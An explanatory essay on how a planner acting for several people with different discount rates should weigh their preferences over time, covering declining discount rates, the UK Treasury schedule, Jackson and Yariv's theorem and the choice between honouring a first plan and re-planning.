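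The result depends on the date at which the planner takes the average. Suppose he averages what a dollar invested today will be worth in 100 years, which is about $2.70 at 1 percent and $868 at 7 percent. The average is about $435, which implies a rate of around 6.3 percent, close to the highest possible rate instead of the lowest. One reply is that a world in which money has grown 868-fold would probably be very rich, so an extra dollar would matter little there. A planner who allows for this gives that case much less weight, which removes at least part of the conflict.

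In Weitzman's 2001 survey of economists, the average rate for long-term projects was 3.96 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points, according to Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*. He described the spread of answers with a gamma distribution, a curve that allows no negative values and has a longer tail on the high side, and so called the method gamma discounting. If m is the average answer and s is the standard deviation, averaging the discount factors gives a rate at time t of

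m / (1 + t × s²/m)

With Weitzman's figures, the rate starts at 3.96 percent and falls to about 2.4 percent after 30 years, 1.2 percent after 100 and 0.5 percent after 300. It keeps falling towards zero because a gamma distribution includes some rates very close to zero. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic and had mostly used it to describe present bias. Heal and Millner show that it can also arise when a planner combines the preferences of people who each discount exponentially. Their derivation assumes that the planner can divide the goods, along with some further conditions.

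The formula treats all of the spread of opinions as a measure of the planner's uncertainty. Mark Freeman and Ben Groom objected in 2015 that part of it reflects ethical views, and the size of the decline depends on how large that part is. Suppose the answers are all estimates of one true rate, with independent errors. The uncertainty about the average of 100 answers is then a tenth of the spread of the individual answers, or about 0.3 percentage points. With that figure, the formula gives a rate of 3.9 percent after 100 years, so the decline almost disappears. But economists read the same papers and probably share many of the same errors, so the right rate lies between 1.2 and 3.9 percent.

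If the answers are ethical views or preferences, asking more people doesn't reduce the spread. The full decline to 1.2 percent may then be appropriate, but as a compromise between people that relies on Harsanyi's premises. The planner would also need a reason to compromise between economists, since the principals are the people who will pay for the sea wall and live behind it.

### Declining rates in government

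Britain introduced declining discount rates in the 2003 edition of the Green Book, the government's manual for judging public projects, and many other governments followed. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026) sets the discount rate at 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, 3 percent for years 31 to 75, and 2.5 percent for years 76 to 125. Under this schedule, £1 million in 100 years is worth about £51,000 today, compared with £32,000 at a constant 3.5 percent.

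The Treasury says the rate declines because the future values of its components are uncertain. These components follow a version of the Ramsey rule: 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe, and 2 percent because people are likely to be richer. So the British schedule is closer to Weitzman's argument of 1998 than to a compromise between patient and impatient citizens. It accounts for disagreement about pure time preference only by using 0.5 percent, the middle of the range from 0 to 1 percent that the Treasury considers plausible. Averaging the discount factors for 0 and 1 percent instead would make little difference. Over 100 years, it would reduce the pure rate from 0.5 percent to an average of about 0.4 percent.

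For projects that last more than 50 years, the Treasury acknowledges the ethical dispute by requiring officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference and explain how the result changes.

Freeman and Groom have since advised the Treasury on these rules. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), they found a sound theoretical case for declining rates but thought the existing schedule was out of date, since it relied on older models and historical American interest rates. They used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 instead. Ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline in rates, but uncertainty about whether the economy might enter a long period of slower growth did justify one. Many of the people they surveyed expected consumption growth to drop from 1.5 percent to 1 percent a year over the next century.

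They recommended 3 percent for the first 30 years, 2.5 percent up to year 75 and 2.25 percent up to year 125, which would raise the present value of £1 million in 100 years to about £78,000. For anything later, they wanted officials to study the effects on welfare directly, because small changes in the assumptions change the results greatly that far ahead. They also recommended dropping the second calculation, which leaves out pure time preference. Officials would instead show the undiscounted costs and benefits in each period, so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately.

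In November 2026 the government confirmed that it was cutting the headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. The University of York (2026) reported that the government accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The government also promised to review the rate every five years.

### Why equal weights are not neutral

The trustee has so far given each sibling a weight of one half. Equal weights have no definite meaning until he chooses the units for measuring each sibling's utility. That choice can change the plan, so equal weights alone may not keep him from taking sides.

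*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026), which studies artificial agents that act for several principals, illustrates this with a hotel that Alice and Bob run together. If they leave it alone, each earns $3 million a year. They can expand it once. In the year they do so, each pays $1 million and earns nothing, and in every later year each earns $6 million. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so both are very impatient, Bob especially. Dollars stand for utility.

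Alice wants to expand at once, and Bob wants never to expand. The table gives the value of each plan in millions. The last column is the sum of their utilities, each multiplied by one minus that person's discount factor.

| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Plain sum | Rescaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 | 5.89 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | **14.11** | 6.11 |
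| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 | **6.14** |
| 4 | 9.40 | 4.47 | 13.86 | 6.11 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 | 6.00 |

The plain sum is highest for a wait of two years, the plan Bahmani and colleagues recommend. Extending the wait from one year to two raises Bob's utility by 0.56 and lowers Alice's by 0.44. Extending it from two years to three would raise Bob's by only 0.19 and lower Alice's by 0.30.

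In the bottom row, where they never expand, Alice and Bob each receive $3 million every year, but this counts as 9 for her and 4.5 for him. The plain sum gives a steady income twice as much value when it goes to Alice, only because she is more patient. Rescaling turns both values into 3, the number of millions each receives per year. Dong-Xuan and Bich use this scale when they compare different discount factors. Using it is equivalent to giving Bob twice Alice's weight in the plain sum, and the best wait becomes three years.

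The effect is larger for the siblings. One unit of enjoyment every year forever is worth 100 units to the sister and about 14 to her brother, a ratio of seven to one. Rescaling therefore gives him seven eighths of the weight and her one eighth. The group's discount rate then starts at 6.25 percent instead of 4 percent, and a benefit in 100 years keeps 4.6 percent of its value instead of 18 percent. The rate still falls towards 1 percent, but much more slowly.

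Harsanyi's theorem can't determine which scale is right. Doubling all of Bob's utilities changes none of his choices, so his preferences fit either set of numbers equally well. Bahmani and colleagues rely on this when they note that a plain sum can represent any set of weights, because the planner can build the weights into the rewards. The planner needs a view on how to compare one person's utility with another's to say that one scale treats Alice and Bob equally.

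The case for the plain sum is that a pleasant day in the wood this summer is as good for the brother as for his sister, and the sum counts it equally for both. The sister has more influence over later years because she cares more about them, just as a person with more at stake in a decision usually counts for more in a sum of utilities. But a visit in 50 years would also be equally pleasant for both when it came, and the plain sum counts hers about 23 times as heavily as his.

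Rescaling gives each sibling the same total influence, with most of the brother's coming early and the sister's spread out over time. This suits a planner who thinks of preferences as something like votes and sees no reason to give patient people more of them. But it makes the brother's enjoyment this summer count seven times as much as his sister's. The weights also depend on how long the plan lasts. If the trustee managed the wood for only ten years, a steady benefit would be worth about 9.6 units to the sister and 7.4 to the brother, so the trustee would need to give the brother only 1.3 times her weight to make the two totals equal.

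A planner could also score each principal's worst available plan 0 and their best 1. For the hotel, waiting one year then ties with waiting two. For the wood, opening now ties with waiting, because there are only two plans and each gives one sibling 1 and the other 0. That tie is hard to accept when the sister would gain 8.1 units from waiting and her brother would lose 0.3, unless the trustee thinks he can't compare their enjoyment at all. Adding a terrible plan to the list also changes the scale, even if nobody would ever choose it.

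No scale gives the siblings' enjoyment equal weight at every date, because their discount factors differ. The plain sum gives them equal weight today and the sister more weight at every later date. The rescaled sum gives the brother more weight until about year 31, and the sister more after that. If the trustee can compare the siblings' enjoyment, the plain sum is easier to defend, since it at least gives equal weight to equal enjoyment when he decides. But if he redoes the calculation in a later year, with equal weights at that date, he may no longer want the plan he chose.

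## Why a group plan does not stay optimal

The trustee is unlikely to reverse the decision to keep the wood shut, because each passing year brings the 20 units of enjoyment closer and makes opening early for 10 less tempting. But many plans that look best for a group today will no longer look best when the group has to carry them out, even if nobody in it has changed their mind.

Suppose a planner is arranging a trip that two friends, Nora and Otto, will take together. Nora's discount factor is 0.9 a year and Otto's is 0.5. They can go in 2040, which would be worth 10 units to each, or save for another year and take a better trip in 2041, worth 13 units to each. The planner adds up their utilities with equal weights.

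In 2030 the planner prefers the later trip. A benefit ten years away keeps 35 percent of its weight for Nora and 0.1 percent for Otto, so Nora's preference for waiting decides the plan. In 2040 the planner recalculates, weighting the two equally and discounting from that date. The 13 units next year are now worth 11.7 to Nora and 6.5 to Otto. The average, 9.1, is less than the value of leaving at once, so the planner gives up the better trip.

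| Years until 2040 | Group's discount factor between 2040 and 2041 | What 13 units in 2041 are worth, in 2040 units | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 11.7 | 2041 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 11.4 | 2041 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 10.5 | 2041 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9.8 | 2040 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 9.1 | 2040 |

Nora and Otto never change their preferences, hers for the 2041 trip and his for the 2040 trip. Only the size of Otto's loss from waiting relative to Nora's gain changes. Measured in 2040, his loss is 3.5 units and her gain is 1.7. Measured in 2030, his loss is about 0.003 units and her gain is 0.59.

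The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv show in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) that adding up the utilities of exponential discounters with different discount factors always produces present bias. When choosing between single benefits, the planner may switch from the later benefit to the earlier one as the date approaches, but it never switches from the earlier to the later. If a group's discount factors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a benefit t years away gets an average weight of 1/(1 + t), which is the simplest hyperbolic curve. A researcher who fits one discount curve to a whole population can therefore find present bias even when no individual has any.

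A planner reverses more often when the principals' discount rates are further apart. With Nora and Otto, the group's discount factor for one more year of waiting is 0.7 when the wait starts now and approaches 0.9 when it starts far in the future, so reversals occur only when the extra year makes the benefit between 11 and 43 percent larger. For the siblings who own the wood, that range is about 1 to 4 percent.

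### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Economists use three different properties to describe preferences that stay the same over time, and some of the disagreement about groups comes from mixing them up. In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) define them by comparing two plans, x and y. Here (a, x) means outcome a in this period, followed by plan x from the next period on.

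- **Time consistency:** the planner ranks (a, x) above (a, y) today exactly when it will rank x above y next period, after a has happened.
- **Time invariance:** the planner ranks x above y today exactly when it will rank x above y next period, counting both plans from the moment of choice.
- **Stationarity:** the planner ranks (a, x) above (a, y) today exactly when it ranks x above y today.

Each condition must hold for all outcomes and plans at every date. Only stationarity can be checked from the planner's preferences at a single date, because the other two conditions compare its preferences today with its preferences later.

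In 2030 the planner makes an advance choice between a trip worth 10 units in 2040 and one worth 13 in 2041. In 2040 it makes a final choice between the same two trips. Suppose it also makes an immediate choice in 2030, between a trip worth 10 units that year and one worth 13 the next. Time consistency requires the advance and final choices to match, time invariance requires the final and immediate choices to match, and stationarity requires the advance and immediate choices to match.

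Any two of the properties therefore imply the third, a result Pakhnin credits to Yoram Halevy (2015). If the advance choice matches the final choice, and the final choice matches the immediate one, then the advance and immediate choices match too. The same reasoning works from any other pair. Nora has all three properties, as does anyone who always discounts exponentially at the same rate, so we can't tell from her behaviour which of them she cares about.

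Pakhnin shows that a person can also have just one of the properties. He describes preferences by a sequence of utility functions, one for each date at which the person might choose. In the first sequence, α and β are both numbers between 0 and 1:

U₀ = u(c₀) + αβu(c₁) + αβ²u(c₂) + …

U₁ = u(c₁) + βu(c₂) + β²u(c₃) + …

U₂ = u(c₂) + βu(c₃) + β²u(c₄) + …

These preferences are time-consistent because each later function is the remainder of the first, apart from a constant multiplier. They are not time-invariant, because date 0 gets extra weight when it is the present, but later dates get no extra weight when they become the present. A woman might have such preferences if she cared especially about 2030 because it was the year of her wedding.

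The second sequence gives the same extra weight to whatever date is the present:

U₀ = u(c₀) + αβu(c₁) + αβ²u(c₂) + …

U₁ = u(c₁) + αβu(c₂) + αβ²u(c₃) + …

U₂ = u(c₂) + αβu(c₃) + αβ²u(c₄) + …

These preferences are time-invariant only, and they describe ordinary present bias. But a group can have them without any biased members. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.9, they are the preferences of a planner who gives a fifth of the weight to people who care only about the current year and the rest to people with a discount factor of 0.9.

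The third sequence is stationary only:

U₀ = u(c₀) + β₀u(c₁) + β₀²u(c₂) + …

U₁ = u(c₁) + β₁u(c₂) + β₁²u(c₃) + …

U₂ = u(c₂) + β₂u(c₃) + β₂²u(c₄) + …

The factors β₀, β₁ and so on are all different. The person discounts exponentially at each date, but their patience changes over the years, perhaps with age.

With α at 0.8 and β at 0.9, each sequence implies choices between 10 units and 13 units a year later. In the stationary case, the factor falls from 0.9 in 2030 to 0.6 in 2040.

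| Preferences | Advance choice (in 2030, for 2040 or 2041) | Final choice (in 2040, for 2040 or 2041) | Immediate choice (in 2030, for 2030 or 2031) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent only | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Time-invariant only | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Stationary only | 13 | 10 | 13 |

The planner who gives Nora and Otto equal weight at every date makes the same choices as the time-invariant person in the middle row.

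### The theorem of Jackson and Yariv

Adding up utilities is only one way to combine preferences, so another method might avoid the reversals. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that no method can do so on the terms they set. Their principals share a common stream, and each discounts exponentially, but at least two have different factors. The planner has a smooth utility function for streams, and it meets two conditions:

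1. If every principal prefers one stream to another, so does the planner.
2. The planner's ranking of two streams stays the same if the same outcome comes before both of them, and it never depends on outcomes that the streams have in common.

Jackson and Yariv call the second condition time consistency. They conclude that the planner must discount exponentially, with the same discount factor as one of the people in the group. If people who share a discount factor also get the same utility from each outcome, the planner's preferences are identical to one person's, and Jackson and Yariv call such a planner dictatorial.

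Jackson and Yariv (2011) set out the proof in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. It begins with a theorem that Tjalling Koopmans published in 1960, which implies that a planner who meets the second condition must value a stream as

u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

with a single discount factor δ. The rest of the proof shows that if δ differs from every principal's factor, there is some choice on which the principals all agree and the planner disagrees with them.

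A planner more patient than both Nora and Otto can make a choice that both would reject. With a discount factor of 0.95, it would choose 11 units next year over 10 now, because it values the 11 at 10.45. Nora values them at 9.9 and Otto at 5.5, so both would take the 10. A planner less patient than both, with a factor of 0.4, would take 10 units now over 22 next year, although both friends would wait.

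The harder case is a planner whose discount factor is between those of the friends. Suppose the planner uses the average, 0.7, and someone proposes a change to the friends' shared plans that adds 47 units this year, takes away 140 next year and adds 100 the year after.

| | This year | Next year | The year after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora (0.9) | 47 | −126 | 81 | +2 |
| Otto (0.5) | 47 | −70 | 25 | +2 |
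| Planner (0.7) | 47 | −98 | 49 | −2 |

Both friends want the change, but the planner rejects it. Otto wants it because he cares little about next year's loss, while Nora wants it because she cares a lot about the gain at the end. The planner is moderately patient, so it gives the loss more weight than Otto does and the gain less weight than Nora does.

The same construction works for any δ. Let the change add 1 − γ units this year, take away 2/δ next year and add 1/δ² the year after. A person with discount factor d then gains

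(1 − d/δ)² − γ

The square is positive for everyone whose discount factor differs from the planner's factor, δ, so they all gain if γ is small enough. The square is zero for the planner, so it loses γ. This is a contradiction unless some principal also has the factor δ, in which case that person loses too and the principals no longer agree. The planner for Nora and Otto must therefore use 0.9 or 0.5. A longer construction shows that it must also share the utility function of the person whose factor it uses.

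A planner who adds up the friends' utilities would accept the change. Like the planner with a constant discount factor, this planner gives next year a weight of 0.7. But it gives the year after a weight of 0.53, the average of 0.81 and 0.25, while the planner with a constant factor gives it only 0.7², or 0.49. The first planner's discount rate falls over time, which leads it to respect the friends' agreement but also to go back on its plan for the trip.

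The proof needs plans that cover at least three dates. If Nora and Otto only chose between single benefits, a planner with a constant factor of 0.7 would never contradict a preference they shared or reverse its choice. It would always choose the 2040 trip. But large projects usually have costs and benefits at many dates. A power station, for example, costs money to build, earns money for decades and then costs money to dismantle.

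The planner could also drop the requirement of a constant discount factor. Jackson and Yariv consider planners who add up discounted utilities over time and respect unanimity. They show that if all the principals get the same utility from each outcome, and the possible utilities have no upper or lower limit, any such planner must use a weighted sum of the principals' utilities. Harsanyi reached the same conclusion using gambles, which this result does not require. Such a planner either copies the time preferences of one person (or of several who share the same factor) or is present-biased.

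### Private streams

In *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), Stéphane Zuber reached a similar result for principals who each have their own stream. He found that a planner who follows the Pareto principle can be time-consistent and ignore the past only if the principals' utilities are additive and the planner takes their weighted sum. For the planner's preferences to be stationary as well, all the principals must have the same constant discount rate.

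Zuber's result has no exception for dictators. A planner who copied only Nora's preferences would be indifferent to giving Otto extra money at no cost to Nora. That violates the usual form of the Pareto principle, under which the planner must prefer a plan that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Jackson and Yariv, by contrast, require the planner to follow a preference only when all the principals have it.

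With private streams, two dates are enough to create a conflict between a planner and the people she serves. Suppose an extra dollar is worth one unit to each friend. Nora gives Otto $10 this year, and he gives her $14 next year. She gains 2.6 units at her own discount factor, and he gains 3 at his. A planner who gives them equal weight and discounts both at 0.7 sees no benefit, since the money only changes hands. Friends who share every outcome cannot trade like this, so there are fewer cases in which they agree on a plan and a planner can contradict them. This is why Jackson and Yariv needed a different proof.

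### How much the theorem rules out

Millner and Heal think Jackson and Yariv were mistaken to subtitle their paper *The Necessity of Time Inconsistency*. The condition that Jackson and Yariv call time consistency is stationarity, since it compares the planner's rankings of earlier and postponed streams at a single date. Stationarity tells us whether the planner will keep to a plan only if the planner will use the same ranking at later dates, which Millner and Heal say Jackson and Yariv assume without stating it. Koopmans and his co-authors had made the same distinction in the 1960s, noting that stationarity concerns a single ordering and implies nothing about the ordering a person will have one period later. Jackson and Yariv come close to conceding this in a footnote, where they say stationarity and time consistency are similar when people evaluate streams in the same way in each period.

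If the planner's ranking is allowed to change with the date, it can give weight to both friends and still keep to its plans. To do so, Millner and Heal show, a planner that adds up utilities has to multiply each principal's weight by that person's discount factor every year and then rescale the weights to sum to 1. Starting from equal weights in 2030, Nora would have 99.7 percent of the weight in 2040 and Otto 0.3 percent. The planner would still value the 13 units at 11.7 and would book the 2041 trip as planned. The plan is time-consistent, though Otto may well ask why his opinion should count for so little by then.

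The objection seems right, but it narrows the conclusion without removing the problem. A planner who adds up utilities and gives lasting weight to people with different discount factors cannot have stationary preferences, so by Halevy's result those preferences must lack time consistency, time invariance or both. Jackson and Yariv's version applies to a planner who starts afresh at each date with the same weights. A government that treats its citizens equally in every budget may be close to such a planner.

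The word "dictatorial" also suggests something worse than the theorem shows. In the theory of voting, a dictator is someone whose preferences prevail whatever the others want. Jackson and Yariv call a planner dictatorial if its preferences for a given group match those of one member, and they point out that a different group may have a different dictator. Pakhnin gives the example of a rule that always follows the person with the median discount factor, which is dictatorial in Jackson and Yariv's sense even though nobody has the power to impose their own preferences.

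Suppose a third friend, with a factor of 0.7, joins the trip. The planner who uses 0.7 can now reject the change of +47, −140 and +100 without violating unanimity, because the newcomer would lose 2 units. The planner now satisfies both of Jackson and Yariv's conditions, even though Nora, Otto and the planner are the same as before. In a country of millions, almost any moderate discount factor will be close to some citizen's, so the theorem puts little practical limit on which constant factor a government can use. But if a few people with the government's own factor would lose from a change, the government may have to reject it even when nearly everyone wants it.

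Other economists keep stationarity and change how the planner combines preferences. Pakhnin reports that Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique (2018) show that a planner can satisfy both the Pareto principle and stationarity by assigning each stream the lowest value any principal gives it. Such a planner does not add up utilities, and it can violate the part of Jackson and Yariv's second condition that requires it to ignore outcomes two streams have in common.

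Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke (2018) weaken the unanimity condition so that the planner must follow a preference only if every member of every generation shares it. Under the friends' proposal, the people alive next year face an immediate loss of 140 units followed by a gain worth at most 90 to them. If they count as separate principals, they would object, so a planner with a factor of 0.7 could turn the proposal down.

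### People as planners in a laboratory

Jackson and Yariv's 2014 paper also reports an experiment on how people choose for a group. They recruited 60 subjects at a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each subject made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three.

Tokens of three colours stood for three dates, so nobody had to wait for a payment. For a group member with discount factor d, a blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one d cents and a grey one d² cents. In the main sessions, subjects saw only the resulting payoffs. Other subjects, who saw the tokens and discount factors in control sessions, chose in much the same way. After each round, the computer paired the subjects at random, and each earned what their partner's choice gave to a randomly drawn member of the group, so subjects chose only for other people. They earned $39 on average, plus $5 for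 turning up.

By using tokens, Jackson and Yariv avoided the usual difficulties of using delayed payments to measure impatience. They could also set each member's discount factor and rule out present bias in the members themselves.

In one pair of choices, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2, the second had a discount factor of 0.9, and the third received 80 cents regardless.

| Stream | First member | Second member | Third member | Total |
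|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens at the first date | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens at the second date | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens at the second date | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens at the third date | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

The subjects chose between the first two streams and, separately, between the last two, which are the same streams one date later. Someone who looks only at the total takes the 105 tokens in the first choice and the 160 in the second, which shows present bias. More than a third of the subjects made this pair of choices. Three quarters took the 105 tokens in the first choice, where that stream has both the larger total and the more equal payoffs. In the second choice they were more divided, because the 160 tokens have the larger total but leave the first member with only 6 cents. A subject who cared mostly about equality would have taken the 105 tokens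 both times.

Two further pairs repeated the test with different starting wealth. Jackson and Yariv classed subjects as time-consistent if their choices matched in every pair, as present-biased if they sometimes took the earlier stream at first and the later one after the postponement, and as future-biased if they did the opposite. Of the 60 subjects, 45 were present-biased and only one was time-consistent. The other 14 were future-biased or fitted none of the three descriptions.

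Carelessness alone can't explain this. A subject who tossed a coin for every choice would match on all three pairs one time in eight, so if all 60 had done so, about seven or eight would have looked consistent by luck. Jackson and Yariv estimate that the probability of random choices producing so many present-biased subjects is around 10⁻²⁸.

They also estimated what the subjects cared about, by assuming that each valued a set of payoffs at

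a × (sum of payoffs) − (1 − a) × (standard deviation of payoffs)

Just under a third of the subjects behaved as if they cared only about the sum, and the rest gave some weight to equality, though usually not much. With a at 0.75 for everyone, the formula accounts for about 72 percent of the choices, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Giving each subject their own value of a raises this to 82 percent.

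The experiment tests stationarity more directly than time consistency, because no subject made a plan and later had the chance to abandon it. In terms of the trip, subjects made the advance and immediate choices but never the final one. A planner who intended to shift the weights over time to keep to the original plan would have given the same answers as one who would later reverse it.

Most subjects also had little reason to think about time, because the payoffs they saw already included the discounting. Someone who believed that a planner should overrule the first member's extreme impatience had no way to act on that belief. Only one partner, in a random role, earned money from each choice, so a subject who wanted that partner to earn the most on average would have picked the larger total. This may have made adding up payoffs seem more natural than it would in a real family or council.

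Factors of 0.2 and 0.9 also make reversals easy to produce. A planner who adds up these two members' payoffs will reverse the choice when both streams are postponed by one date if the later stream is between 29 and 82 percent larger than the earlier one. The experiment's 160 tokens are 52 percent more than its 105, which is within that range. With the siblings' factors of 0.99 and 0.93, a one-year postponement would reverse the choice only if the later stream were between 4.07 and 4.17 percent larger. So the experiment gives good evidence that people roughly add up payoffs when they choose for others, but is a poor guide to how often groups with milder disagreements would reverse their plans.

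## Keeping the first plan or choosing afresh

The plan with the highest plain sum for Alice and Bob's hotel was to wait two years and then expand. After two years, nothing about the hotel or its owners has changed, including Alice's discount factor of 2/3 and Bob's of 1/3. So if the planner gives them equal weight again, waiting another two years before expanding has the highest sum.

The planner can keep to the first plan and expand. It can restart, choosing again at every date with the original weights. Or it can work out what it will want to do later and pick the best plan that it will follow.

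### How the weights have to drift

To honour the first plan, the planner has to rank what remains of it as it did at the start. At the start, everything Alice would receive from next year onwards counted for her weight times her discount factor times its utility to her next year. When next year arrives, she no longer discounts that utility, so her weight has to absorb the missing factor. The same goes for Bob. This is the reason for Millner and Heal's rule that each principal's weight shrinks by his or her own discount factor every year. After t years, with the weights rescaled to sum to 1, principal i has a weight of

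wᵢdᵢᵗ / (w₁d₁ᵗ + w₂d₂ᵗ + …)

where the w's are the weights at the first date and the d's are the discount factors. For the hotel, the rule gives these values, in millions:

| Year | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Expand now | Wait one more year | Wait two more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 6.50 | 7.00 | **7.06** |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 8.00 | **8.11** | 8.00 |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | **9.20** | 9.00 | 8.76 |

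In year 2 the planner expands, as it intended. Alice's weight relative to Bob's doubles every year, so after ten years it is 1,024 times as large. Alcalá (2016) notes in *On the time consistency of collective preferences* that under this rule every weight except the most patient person's tends towards zero without reaching it. He also shows that this drift arises when a group with different discount factors divides its consumption and savings efficiently over time, even if nobody imposes it from outside.

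The planner's choices can also be described without saying that Bob loses influence. They are exactly the choices it would make if it kept the weights at 50 to 50 forever but measured everyone's utility from year 0. On that description, a benefit in year 2 counts for only a ninth of its value to Bob because that is how he valued it in year 0. Millner and Heal point out that we cannot tell from Bob's choices which description is right, since he would choose the same way under both.

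### Restarting with equal weights

A planner that restarts every year decides each time to wait two more years, so it never expands the hotel. Bob does better under this endless waiting, which is worth 4.50 to him in year 0, compared with 4.22 under the first plan. No other plan for the hotel suits him better. Alice does worse, getting 9.00 instead of 9.89, and the sum of their values is lower.

It can do so when changing the plan carries a penalty. Suppose Nora and Otto, whose discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, have already booked the 2040 trip, worth 10 units to each. The travel firm will exchange it for the 2041 trip, worth 13 units to each, or change it back, but only in 2030 and 2040. Each change takes 0.2 units from each friend.

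In 2030 the exchange raises the friends' average utility by 0.29 units before the fee, so the planner pays. In 2040 the planner restarts with equal weights, finds that changing back would raise their average utility by 0.9 units, and pays again. The friends go on the trip they originally booked, and each has paid two fees. Both would have preferred the planner to leave the booking alone.

Philosophers call someone who can lose in this way a money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a man who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He pays a dollar for each of three trades and ends up with the computer he started with. His preferences form a cycle at a single moment. The planner's ranking has no cycle at any date, and the planner can lose only because the ranking changes between dates.

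### Planning around later choices

The planner could have avoided both fees by thinking ahead. In 2030 it could have predicted that it would change the booking back in 2040, so it had no reason to pay for the first change. The economist Robert Strotz proposed this approach, called consistent planning, in 1956. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (Deng, Yu and Zhang, 2023) describes the planner as treating its later choices as a constraint and doing the best it can today. In 1968 Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak turned the idea into a game whose players are the decision makers at successive dates.

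Foreseeing its later choices does not help the planner with the hotel. Expanding now is worth 13 in total, while every other plan, including never expanding, is worth at least 13.5. So the planner prefers to wait today whatever it expects to do later, and it knows it will prefer to wait again next year.

| Planner | Hotel | Trip |
|---|---|---|
| Honours the first plan | Expands after two years | Pays one fee, goes in 2041 |
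| Restarts | Never expands, though it always means to | Pays two fees, goes in 2040 |
| Foresees its later choices | Never expands, and knows it | Pays no fee, goes in 2040 |

The foreseeing planner could get the hotel expanded only by binding itself in advance, for instance by signing a contract in year 0 with a builder who charges heavily for cancellation. People who distrust their own future choices do something similar when they join a pension scheme that penalises early withdrawals.

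Predicting later choices can also be harder than it is here. Deng and colleagues study a planner who must decide when to stop waiting and take a payoff that changes at random. They take any stopping rule, let the planner stop earlier wherever it would prefer to, and repeat until it wants no further changes. This can lead to several rules, and the planner would follow any one of them if it expected to keep following it. In some of their examples, none of these rules is best from every starting point.

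Drugeon and Wigniolle (2015), in *On Time-Consistent Policy Rules for Heterogeneous Discounting Programs*, apply the idea to divisible goods. They treat the planner as a series of "incarnations", one for each date, each adding up the principals' utilities from that date on. If the principals have equal weights and differ only in patience, then at any given date they all consume the same amount.

In one example, a planner has $2 million to spend on twins, Ada and Bertha, whose yearly discount factors are 0.8 and 0.95. The money earns no interest, and a given percentage increase in spending always adds the same amount to a twin's utility. With equal weights, the planner spends $80,000 on each twin in the first year, whether it keeps its first plan or chooses afresh each year and foresees its later choices. Under the first plan, spending on Ada then falls by 20 percent a year and spending on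 Bertha by 5 percent. Under the foreseeing planner, both fall by 8 percent a year, so Ada gets more than under the first plan and Bertha gets less.

| | Ada's spending after ten years | Bertha's spending after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | $8,600 | $47,900 |
| Foreseeing planner | $34,800 | $34,800 |

Ada is better off with the foreseeing planner and Bertha is worse off. Drugeon and Wigniolle prove that this happens generally in a model of this kind, and that the sum of utilities, seen from the first date, is lower than under the first plan. They still think their solution is more robust, because later incarnations would overturn the first plan if they could.

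That may be so, but the foreseeing planner also misses a trade that would help both twins, in which Bertha gives Ada $95 in the first year in return for $100 a year later. The planner cannot promise to let the repayment stand, because next year it will want to make their spending equal again. Millner and Heal find in a similar model that the planner would do better by its own standard, at every date, if it gave each person a suitable share of the money at the outset and then did not intervene. Handing control to another planner who favours patient people would also help, but at each date the original planner would be tempted to take control back. Both remedies need a power to commit, and a planner with that power could have kept its first plan.

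### Has the impatient principal already had her share?

Millner and Heal use the twins to argue for keeping the first plan. In their story the twins inherit a fortune at 60, and the planner gives each of them half and leaves. If we keep the figures above, each starts with $1 million. Ada spends a fifth of what she has left every year, and Bertha spends a twentieth. Ten years later Ada has about $107,000 and Bertha has $599,000. A planner that restarts would now even things out by taking about $246,000 from Bertha. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, and the argument behind that reaction seems to be:

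1. The division was fair on the day the planner made it.
2. Ada has already had most of her share, because she wanted it early.
3. Someone who has had her share early, by her own choice, has no claim to part of another person's.
4. So the planner should not equalise again.

The twins' case easily satisfies the first premise, since they received equal sums on an obviously important date. The premise is less certain in the hotel case, because whether the starting weights are fair depends on the scale used to measure Alice's and Bob's utilities.

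Other cases differ most from the twins' on the second premise. Bob has had two early years without the cost of an expansion that Alice wanted to begin at once, but Otto has had nothing. If the planner keeps to the 2041 trip, Otto and Nora both go without a trip in 2040, yet Otto's weight has still fallen to 0.3 percent by then. The planner can truthfully tell him that in 2030 he hardly cared what happened in 2040, but this is a much weaker answer than the one it can give Ada, who has spent the money.

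Millner and Heal offer two reasons for the third premise. Ada may still enjoy remembering her extravagant decade, in which case her bank balance understates how well off she is. Or the date of the inheritance may matter morally in itself, so that a fair planner counts everything each sister has received since then. Someone who doubts both reasons could reply that Ada's poverty at 70 deserves help whatever caused it. That supports making sure she can pay her bills, as it would if she had lost the money in a fire, but not giving her half of what remains. A planner known to restart would also discourage saving, since Bertha could expect to lose half of every extra dollar she kept.

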